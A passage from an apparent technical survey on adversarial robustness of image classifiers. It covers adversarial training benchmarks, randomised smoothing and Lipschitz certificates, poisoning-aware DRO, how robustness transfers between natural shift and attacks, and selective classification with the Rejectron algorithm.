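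In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a better result than the top entry's. They trained a large vision transformer for 10,000 epochs, or rounds of training, on Google's TPU v4-256 hardware. Images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, were essential. In a shorter test with a smaller transformer, robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack rose from 57% with only the original images to 74% when nine tenths of the training images were synthetic. Synthetic data help with robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving.

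Huang and colleagues also used a diffusion model in another way, training the classifier's internal features to resemble the diffusion model's. With 50 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs, this raised a smaller transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The result depends heavily on which attack the defender expects. The same model was correct on 95.13% of clean images and 91.74% of images attacked at a radius of 2/255. Against an attacker with a 2-norm limit of 0.5, it scored 73.68%, while a larger transformer that Wu and colleagues trained for that limit reached 86.06%.

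Training a model to be robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with a 2-norm limit to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it was 8.5 points. Papers that introduce robust models rarely report this difference, so a buyer who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by 2 points or 10.

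A perfect score at this radius may not make sense. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that people gave attacked CIFAR-10 images their original label about 90% of the time. In roughly 10% of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that this label no longer fitted. Extrapolating from 2024 methods, the paper estimates that matching the human score would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Better methods could change that estimate, but they could not remove the errors that occur because the perturbation radius is too large for the image.

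### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee for a network of any design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the standard version in 2019. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, classifies the noisy copy with the network, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most common class. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of its noisy copies, so it cannot much alter how often the network outputs each class.

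*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in guarantees, makes this precise. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives a given class, and let Φ⁻¹ convert a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. If the attacker moves the input by a 2-norm distance r, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most r/σ, whatever network the defender uses. The top class, with probability p_A, therefore stays ahead of the runner-up, with probability p_B, as long as r is below

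R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and the top class has a probability of 0.99. The runner-up has at most 0.01, and the two converted values are 2.326 and −2.326. The certified radius is

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

No smaller change can alter the answer. A change of size 0.5, for example, can lower the top class's probability from 0.99 to about 0.91 at worst.

For every prediction, the defender has to estimate p_A from noisy copies of the input, because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Even if the network assigns every copy the same class, the defender needs 688 copies to establish with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. With 10,000 copies all assigned the same class, the radius rises to 1.60, and with 100,000 it rises to 1.91, so ten times the computation adds only 0.31. A larger σ also increases the radius for a given p_A, but the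 added noise hides more of the image and makes it harder to keep p_A high.

Smoothing requires a network that can classify noisy inputs well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for smoothing with Laplace noise, which suits attacks whose changes are limited in 1-norm. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one early method certified 10.6% of images with an ordinary network and 55.7% with a network trained on noisy images. The paper's own method reaches 84.3% and is faster, but it treats the network as locally linear, so that figure depends on how accurate that approximation is.

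A radius of 1.16 can't be compared directly with 8/255, because the first is a 2-norm distance and the second is a max-norm distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 moves the image by a 2-norm distance of 1.74, which is outside the certificate. The certificate covers changes of only about 5/255 to every value. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same radius covers a change of less than one brightness level per value. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that converting 2-norm certificates in this way can give the best available certified results against max-norm attackers.

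The main alternative against 2-norm attackers is a network whose output cannot change much when its input changes slightly. If the score that separates two classes changes by at most K per unit of distance, a score of 0.5 guarantees that the answer stays the same within a radius of 0.5/K. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a valid K, but it is often far too high. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give K = 1,024. Developers therefore design layers that preserve distances, which keeps K at 1. The certificate then needs no random sampling and holds with certainty rather than with high probability.

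*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design up to 2 billion parameters. The largest model, trained on two machines with eight H100 processors each, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a 2-norm radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, a 512-million-parameter model trained with synthetic data certified 81.7% of images at a radius of 36/255. The table lists these results alongside those from attacks.

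| Model | Data | Attack limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Max-norm 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | – |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Max-norm 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% | – |
| Huang and colleagues | ImageNet | Max-norm 4/255 | 76.30% | 56.42% | – |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2-norm 36/255 | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
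| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 2-norm 36/255 | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 2-norm 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

The certified 81.7% does not mean that this model is more robust than the one with 74.97%, because the certificate covers much smaller changes to the image. An attacker who changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image equally can move each by less than one level under a 2-norm limit of 36/255, compared with 8 levels in the first row. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound, and the model's true accuracy under attack may be well above it. Huang and colleagues note that certified models often do worse under real attacks than adversarially trained ones. A defender who chooses certification usually gives up some measured robustness in exchange for a guarantee that no future attack within the radius can push accuracy below the certified figure.

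### When the hard examples are poison

Everything in this section so far assumes clean training data. If an attacker has poisoned the data, DRO by reweighting can increase the influence of the poisoned examples.

Suppose a model's losses on ten training examples are eight 1s, one 4 and one 10. Ordinary training minimises their average, 2.2. DRO on the worst fifth minimises the average of the two largest losses, 7. Trimming the worst fifth, as in the robust methods described earlier, removes those two examples and minimises the average of the rest, 1.

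DRO is the right choice if the two examples come from a rare but genuine group, because trimming would remove that group from the training data. If the examples are poison, DRO concentrates all of training on the attacker's data. As with the 100 measurements earlier, we cannot tell from the numbers alone which case applies.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proposed a compromise in *DORO*, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. The method assumes that a fraction α of the observed data are outliers and the rest are clean. It trains the model to minimise the lowest DRO loss that removing a fraction α of the data can give. In practice, the algorithm drops the fraction α of examples with the highest losses from each batch and applies DRO to the rest.

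With α = 10%, DORO drops the example with a loss of 10. The worst fifth of the remaining nine examples amounts to 1.8 examples, which is the one with a loss of 4 and 0.8 of an example with a loss of 1. Their average is

(4 + 0.8 × 1) / 1.8 ≈ 2.67

This works well if the 10 is poison and the 4 belongs to a rare group. If the reverse is true, DORO discards the rare example and gives extra weight to the poison, which combines the faults of both methods.

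DORO's guarantee requires that very large losses be rare in the clean data, and the defender must estimate α. Zhai and colleagues found that DORO made DRO more accurate and more stable on real datasets. Those datasets contained natural outliers, which are easier to handle than an attacker who knows the defence. The poisoning experiments described earlier showed that such an attacker can keep the losses of poisoned examples low enough to escape trimming. DORO would then keep those examples, and if their losses were still above average, the second step would amplify their influence.

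Li and colleagues avoid the conflict by using an order-1 Wasserstein ball, whose adversary moves inputs instead of raising the weight of examples with high losses. For the linear models they study, this form of DRO is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the model's weights, as the previous section showed. The penalty does not depend on the data, so poison cannot corrupt it, and only the average loss still needs protection.

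Their algorithm keeps a coefficient for each training example and alternates between two updates. It adjusts the coefficients using the raw data, including any poison. It then adjusts the model's weights, which requires an average of the inputs multiplied by those coefficients, and it computes this average with a robust estimator similar to the filter described earlier. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting worst-case loss is within an error of order

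‖w‖ · σ · s · √α

of the best possible, where ‖w‖ is the size of the best model's weights, σ² limits the variance of honest inputs in every direction, and s is the steepest slope of the loss. The error does not grow with the number of features, and four times as much poison only doubles it. The number of examples needed is of order d/α, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features and 1% poison, that is about 100,000, leaving out constants.

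This was the first efficient method with a proven guarantee against both problems at once, but its assumptions are restrictive. The loss must be convex with a limited slope, which allows the hinge loss but excludes the squared loss, and the proof does not extend to neural networks. The method also offers little to rare groups, because the analysis treats honest inputs that lie very far from the rest as outliers. This adds little to the average error, but the model may learn almost nothing about the people those inputs describe.

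## Whether robustness carries over between natural shift and attack

Developers can fairly easily measure how well a model tolerates natural shift, for example by testing it on photographs from a new camera, but measuring how well it resists attack is harder. It would be convenient if a model that tolerated natural shift also withstood attacks, or if adversarial training also prepared a model for new cameras and bad weather. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly with images and evasion attacks.

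### Errors in noise and the nearest attack

The clearest theoretical link between natural shift and attack concerns random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that if noise causes even a few errors, an attacker can usually cause one with a much smaller change to the input.

Suppose that the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at a distance d from an image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noise causes an error when this number exceeds d, so an error rate of μ means that

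d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion used earlier for randomised smoothing.

A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. If 1% of noisy copies cause an error, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.326 ≈ 0.23 away, so an attacker who knows the right direction can succeed with a change about 170 times smaller than the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise has a typical length of about 5.5 and the boundary is still 0.23 away, so the change is about 24 times smaller than the noise.

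The formula also shows that a low error rate in noise guarantees little. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.31. Moving it to 0.5, a common 2-norm radius in CIFAR-10 tests, requires no more than about one error per 3.5 million noisy copies.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula need not hold for them. If a model erred only on the 1% of noisy copies furthest from the original image, the nearest error in the example above would be about 39 away from the original. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies a weaker result that holds for every model. If the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Small attacks must therefore exist for many noisy images, but the theorem does not show that they exist for clean ones.

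The evidence for clean images is experimental. Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image reached a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of the distances they found were close to those predicted for a flat decision boundary. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so testing with noise had not revealed the easiest attack.

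Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on noisy images, and training on noisy images made it moderately more resistant to attack. Both methods improved average accuracy on a benchmark of 15 corruptions. Adversarial training helped more with blur, and noise training helped more with noise. However, both did worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

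Even tolerance of noise can be fragile. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of very noisy photographs correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression, although the compression made little visible difference. In one exception to the link between tolerating noise and resisting attacks, an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small attacks but was no more accurate on noisy images.

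### Models trained for shift, then attacked

Noise is only one kind of shift, and *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on a wider range. The published version (2024) covers 706 models. For CIFAR-10, half of the shift score comes from four other collections of images in the same ten classes, and half comes from 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity.

The table compares two leading methods for handling corruptions, CARD-Deck and PLAT, with the adversarially trained model that did best under attack. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

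| Model | Clean images | Shifted images | Attacked images | Shifted and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |

A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on shifted images would pick CARD-Deck, which gains 7.5 percentage points on those images but loses about 70 under attack. The noise formula makes this less surprising, because resisting an attack can require an error rate in noise below one in a million, while a model with 83.5% accuracy still errs on about one shifted image in six.

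Training on far more data does not close the gap either. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions, and it classifies an image by finding the class description that fits best. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that one version scored 76.6% on ImageNet and 71.7% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. It scored 77.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that an older network had misclassified. It scored 0% on all three when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

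A model that tolerates one natural shift may not tolerate another. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large pretrained models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary image edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. These models turn an image into a list of numbers that other software uses for tasks such as classification. The edits changed the numbers enough for the researchers to call the models generally non-robust, and also reduced accuracy on those tasks.

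### Models trained against attack, then shifted

For the opposite direction, the main difficulty is choosing a fair comparison. A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, so a high score there may have nothing to do with a defence. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, deal with this by first fitting a curve β to 78 ordinary models. The curve predicts a model's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on standard ones. They then define

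effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on standard images)

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice, so researchers also calculate relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that the defence causes. Suppose a model scores 76% on standard images and 64% on shifted ones, as the curve predicts. A defence changes these scores to 70% and 61%. If ordinary models with 70% standard accuracy score 58% on shifted images, the defended model has an effective robustness of 3 points. Its relative robustness is −3 points, because the defence lowered its shifted accuracy from 64% to 61%.

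Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was almost unrelated to robustness under attack, with a correlation of −0.05, and only weakly related to robustness to corruptions, at 0.24. Training on much larger and more varied datasets helped most across several natural shifts, but the gains were small. In the best case, the accuracy lost on ImageNetV2 fell from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

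Adversarial training did help on two sets of video clips, where each model was tested on the frame it handled worst among about 20 nearly identical ones. This test is closer to an attack than most natural shifts are, because it picks the most harmful of many small changes. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed the benefit. Results were better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7.

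A deployed model may also face an attacker after its data have shifted. In the OODRobustBench tests, natural shifts and corruptions lowered the robust accuracy of models trained against max-norm attacks by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. The fall on CIFAR-10 was 30 points in fog and 32 under changes in contrast. Some methods had particular weaknesses, and one lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

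Under most of these shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images rose linearly with robust accuracy on standard ones, but often slowly. For ImageNet images in fog, 10 more points of robust accuracy on standard images brought only about one more point. Li, Wang and colleagues extended these trends to a model with perfect robust accuracy on standard images and predicted that it would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. That is a long extrapolation, since the best CIFAR-10 model in their comparison had reached about 71% on standard images. A new training method could beat the trend, and larger datasets and better network designs already raised robustness somewhat. But one attempt to combine adversarial training with a technique for natural shift did worse than adversarial training alone, scoring 43.3% rather than 49.4% under attack on standard images and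 26.2% rather than 30.2% under attack on shifted ones.

### Why adversarial training can favour the background

Adversarial training can make a model less robust to natural shift by making it rely more on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues prove this for linear regression.

Suppose a core feature c always equals the true value y and has variance 1. A spurious feature s equals c plus noise with standard deviation 0.2. Model A outputs c, and model B outputs the average of c and s. The attacker can change the features by up to 0.5 in 2-norm.

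1. Without an attack, A makes no errors and B has an average squared error of 0.01. Ordinary training prefers A.
2. A puts a weight of 1 on one feature, so the attacker can spend the whole budget there and shift the prediction by 0.5.
3. B puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature. The attacker has to divide the budget, and by the dual-norm identity the prediction moves by only 0.5 × √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.35.
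4. Under attack, the average squared error is 0.25 for A and 0.19 for B. Adversarial training prefers B.
5. In use, the correlation between c and s disappears. A still makes no errors, but B's average squared error rises to 0.51.

The outcome depends on how the attacker's budget works, as the table shows.

| Situation | Error of A (core only) | Error of B (both features) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.01 |
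| 1-norm attacker | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 2-norm attacker | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Max-norm attacker | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Max-norm attacker, s on a scale ten times larger | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| No attack, correlation gone | 0 | 0.51 |

As in the earlier example with 100 sensors, spreading the weight brings no benefit against a max-norm attacker. That changes if the scale of the spurious feature s is ten times larger. B can then make the same prediction with a tenth of the weight on s, so a change of 0.5 in s hardly affects the prediction. An image background could be such a feature if turning grass into sand took a larger change than disguising the animal.

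The theory treats core and spurious features as separate, but in photographs they often are not. Moayeri and colleagues therefore tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained against 2-norm attacks and half against max-norm attacks.

ImageNet-9 measures how much a model relies on backgrounds by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. When the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while a ResNet-50 trained against strong 2-norm attacks lost 18.9%. Measured in percentage points, nine of the ten models trained against 2-norm attacks and five of the ten trained against max-norm attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks.

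The Waterbirds task is to tell land birds from water birds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of bird. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer. The accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger for all of the 2-norm models and 60% of the max-norm models than for their ordinary counterparts.

On ObjectNet, where backgrounds and viewpoints change, adversarially trained models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary models did. On ImageNet-C, where images are corrupted but backgrounds still match their objects, all models kept roughly the same share. This comparison also supports the explanation, because adversarial training did extra harm only where the shift broke spurious correlations.

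It also means that spurious features can sometimes help against an attacker. In another experiment, the researchers gave CIFAR-10 images a faint red or green tint correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the trained model was under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. Training a model to ignore all spurious features could therefore lower its robust accuracy.

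### When the trade-off reverses

The mixed results for max-norm training suggest that the harm is not inevitable. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, work out when the effect changes sign for a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Their analysis uses the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and each feature's separability, which is higher when its two values form clusters that are further apart relative to their spread.

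They find that small max-norm changes to the training data can reduce reliance on the spurious feature in two cases:

- The spurious correlation is moderate. The benefit then holds for a wide range of separabilities.
- The correlation is strong, but the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one.

If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate, training on the altered data makes the model worse on balanced test data. Small 2-norm changes do not consistently help in any of these cases.

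A simple example suggests why. Suppose the core feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the spurious feature takes the same two values but agrees with the label only 60% of the time. The spurious feature's average for the first class is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A max-norm attacker moves both features by 0.1 towards the wrong class. The core average falls only from 1 to 0.9, but the spurious average halves from 0.2 to 0.1, so the spurious feature becomes much less useful to the model. If the spurious feature agreed with the label 95% of the time, its average would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8, and the core feature would keep an advantage only if its values for the two classes were far enough apart. A 2-norm attacker instead concentrates on whichever feature the model already uses most, which is often the core one.

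This helps explain why only about half of Moayeri and colleagues' max-norm models relied more on backgrounds. But the 2026 analysis uses simulated data and very small perturbations, and its proofs cover a simplified form of adversarial training in which the attacker alters the data only once. Simulations of the usual method gave similar results. A developer would find the conditions hard to check on real photographs, because there is no straightforward way to measure how separable a background is.

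### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar data

Detecting faked faces is a security task where all this can affect a defence in use. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors on one dataset, FaceForensics++, and tested them on new images from that dataset and on Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a different face-swapping method. They attacked the detectors with PGD, FGSM (a single step along the gradient) and FPBA, which also alters patterns in the image's frequencies. Each attack could change a pixel value by at most 9/255.

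The table gives average results for the five detectors. The last column gives the AUC without an attack, which is the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine image.

| Attacks used in training | Attack success, same dataset | Attack success, new dataset | AUC on new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 53.0% | 79.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 58.4% | 81.7% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 66.1% | 82.5% |
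| FPBA | 28.6% | 47.5% | 81.9% |
| All three | 1.1% | 59.1% | 82.1% |

Training on all three attacks almost eliminated successful attacks on the original dataset but made them more common on the new one. Training on FPBA was the only version that reduced them there, and only slightly. Every version of adversarial training made the detectors slightly better at handling the natural shift to the new dataset when there was no attack, but most versions also made them easier to attack there. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned to recognise traces of the particular attacks in their training data.

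The success rate counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the attack. The improved AUC makes ordinary mistakes a less likely explanation for the increase, but AUC does not depend on the threshold at which a detector calls an image fake, so a badly placed threshold could account for some of it. The researchers designed the attacks against the original detectors, so an attacker who targeted a retrained detector would probably succeed more than 1.1% of the time, even on the original dataset.

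### Adding robustness to large pretrained models

Many developers now fine-tune a large pretrained model, meaning they adapt it instead of training a new one. Since CLIP already handles natural shift well, an obvious way to add resistance to attack is to fine-tune it on adversarial images. Wang, Xie and colleagues compare two existing methods of this kind, TeCoA and FARE, with their own model, ΔCLIP. TeCoA and FARE fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet photographs, whereas ΔCLIP used adversarial training from the start of image training, on about a billion captioned web images. The table shows the stronger version of each fine-tuned model, with attacks limited to 4/255.

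| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6% | 71.7% | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 39.6% | 19.8% | 42.5% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 43.9% | 23.7% | 35.4% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 63.3% | 46.1% | 60.0% | 42.9% |

Fine-tuning made CLIP more resistant to attack, but CLIP lost much of its tolerance of natural shift. A milder version of TeCoA raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 80.1% but lowered its ObjectNet accuracy from 68.9% to 47.6%, so measuring ImageNet accuracy alone would have missed the loss.

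Adversarial training may not be the only cause, because fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also make a model less general. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on clean images also made it somewhat less sensitive to changes in its input. The paper argues that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's image features less expressive, and advises against using adversarial fine-tuning as the only defence for large pretrained models.

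ΔCLIP kept much more of both kinds of robustness, and even beat CLIP on ImageNet-R, 91.3% to 89.1%. But it is a larger model with different training data, so we can't tell from Wang, Xie and colleagues' comparison how much of the gain comes from adversarial training at scale. Adversarial training also typically takes five to ten times as much compute as standard CLIP training. Changing the fine-tuning method may take less. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) keeps CLIP's original task of matching images with text during adversarial fine-tuning, and reports that this significantly improves robustness across datasets and natural shifts.

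Developers with little data of their own also have to choose a starting model. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks on six datasets. The researchers fine-tuned each network against max-norm attacks, then tested it on other attacks and on common corruptions. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, despite the popularity of newer designs. When computing power for fine-tuning was limited, networks that had already been adversarially trained clearly did best. All the networks had at most 90 million parameters, so the ranking may not apply to much larger ones.

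### Which shifts and attacks the evidence links

Robustness carries over best between changes that resemble each other. Models that resist small pixel changes also tend to be more accurate on images with random noise or blur, and more consistent across neighbouring video frames. Robustness also carries over between attacks that limit pixel changes in slightly different ways. In the OODRobustBench tests, robust accuracy at one norm and radius explained more than 70% of the variation between models at other norms and radii.

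The link weakens quickly for other attacks. On CIFAR-10, models' robust accuracy against max-norm attacks was a good guide to their resistance to colour changes, but it explained almost none of the variation in their resistance to an attack that slightly bends the image. The best model in the earlier table scored 70.7% against the attack it was trained to resist but averaged 35.8% against six others. Another model scored 53.8% against the same attack and averaged 46.2% against the other six. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect might reasonably prefer the second model.

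There is little sign of a general link between robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to changes in background, viewpoint or the source of the photographs. Training against attacks can make a model worse at handling new backgrounds, and training for robustness to corruptions can leave it almost defenceless against an attacker. Very large and varied datasets improve tolerance of natural shift, but CLIP's score of 0% shows that they do not by themselves make a model resistant to attack.

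None of these experiments involved poisoned training data. Methods for ignoring backgrounds may not help against a backdoor trigger, even though the trigger is also a spurious feature, planted by an attacker. Those methods often depend on examples that break the correlation, such as cows on beaches, and a developer who does not know what the trigger looks like cannot collect images that show it with the correct label.

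## Refusing to predict when the data have moved

Most of the defences described so far assume a limit on the attack, such as a perturbation radius or a contamination fraction. If nothing limits the test data, no classifier that has to answer every time can be safe. Almost every trained model gets some inputs wrong, and an attacker who finds one of them can send it repeatedly, however low the model's ordinary error rate is.

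Other inputs are so unfamiliar that the training data do not determine their labels. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019, whose training data include no scans showing the effects of COVID-19.

In selective classification, a model may refuse to answer. The model consists of a classifier h and a set S of inputs that h answers. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) describe its performance by its coverage, which is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 8 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1%.

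They show that, for any given coverage, the lowest selective risk comes from refusing the inputs with the lowest ratio

p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c is the distribution of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w the distribution of those it gets wrong. Nobody knows these distributions, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from an input's distance to training examples that the model classified correctly and incorrectly. Combined with the model's own confidence, this outperformed earlier rules under natural covariate shift. But an attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong and the rule accepts. Repeating that input changes p_w completely, while a score computed from old data stays the same.

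### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this problem by looking at the test inputs, without their labels, before deciding what to refuse. Let D be the distribution of training inputs, D′ that of test inputs, and f the true labelling rule. They limit two quantities:

errors = probability over x from D′ that x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)

refusals = probability over x from D that x is not in S

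A method that keeps both small for every D and D′ is called a PQ learner, after the letters the paper uses for the two distributions. The definition counts refusals on ordinary data instead of test data because refusing all the test data may be the right decision when they look nothing like the training data. The refusal rate on the test data is at most the rate on ordinary data plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If an attacker replaces 20% of the inputs and the model refuses 1% of ordinary ones, it refuses at most 21% in total.

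Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training data in the usual way.
2. Collect a batch of unlabelled test inputs.
3. Consider every rule in the model family that agrees with h on all the training examples. Find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
4. If they disagree on no more than a share ε of the batch, stop.
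5. Otherwise, refuse every input on which h and c disagree, and go back to step 3.

The developer can carry out step 3 with ordinary training. They label the training examples with h's labels and the remaining test inputs with the opposite of h's labels, give the training examples a much higher weight, and fit a model to the combined data.

Errors are limited because the true rule f also agrees with h on the training data. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would disagree with h that often, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

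Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with a rule that labels numbers as positive inside some interval and negative outside it. If the training data have positive examples at 4 and 6 and negative ones at 2 and 8, the true interval starts somewhere between 2 and 4 and ends between 6 and 8. If h is the interval from 4 to 6, the interval c from just above 2 to just below 8 fits the training data equally well but disagrees with h throughout both gaps. If many test inputs fall in the gaps, the algorithm refuses to predict in both, and every remaining answer is certain to be right.

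The test inputs matter more when all the training examples are negative, as when a developer must detect illegal images but has none to train on. Suppose there are 10,000 negative examples along the line. The true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, and refusing every gap would mean refusing almost every input. But if an attacker sends 500 copies of one input in a batch of 10,000, one gap holds at least 5% of the batch. With ε = 1%, Rejectron refuses each gap that holds more than 100 test inputs and answers "negative" elsewhere. The true interval lies within a single gap, so the model makes at most 100 errors. It refuses fewer than 100 gaps, each typically containing about 0.01% of ordinary data, so these refusals affect roughly 1% of ordinary inputs.

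The general result has the same form. Let d be the VC dimension of the model family, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way (two for intervals). With n training examples and n test inputs, errors are at most of order ε and refusals of order d/(nε), leaving out logarithmic factors. Setting the two equal gives

ε = √(d/n)

For d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 0.01. Without a shift, the ordinary bound is d/n, or 0.0001, so protection against arbitrary test data makes the bound a hundred times larger. With constants and logarithms included, the proven bound for an attacked batch is about 0.06 at these values. No algorithm can improve on the order √(d/n) for every family, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data. For a large neural network, d can exceed n, and then the bound gives no guarantee.

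### Repeated letters and capital letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. They made two test sets of 48,000 images each, and half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second set, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256.

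SelectiveNet, the comparison method, is a neural network that learns when to refuse but does not use the test data. Its error rate was 0.81% on the set with capitals and 76.78% on the set with copies. The second figure is presumably for the copies alone, since the other half of that set was ordinary letters. The simplified algorithm trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and refuses inputs that clearly belong to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on both test sets and refused few ordinary images.

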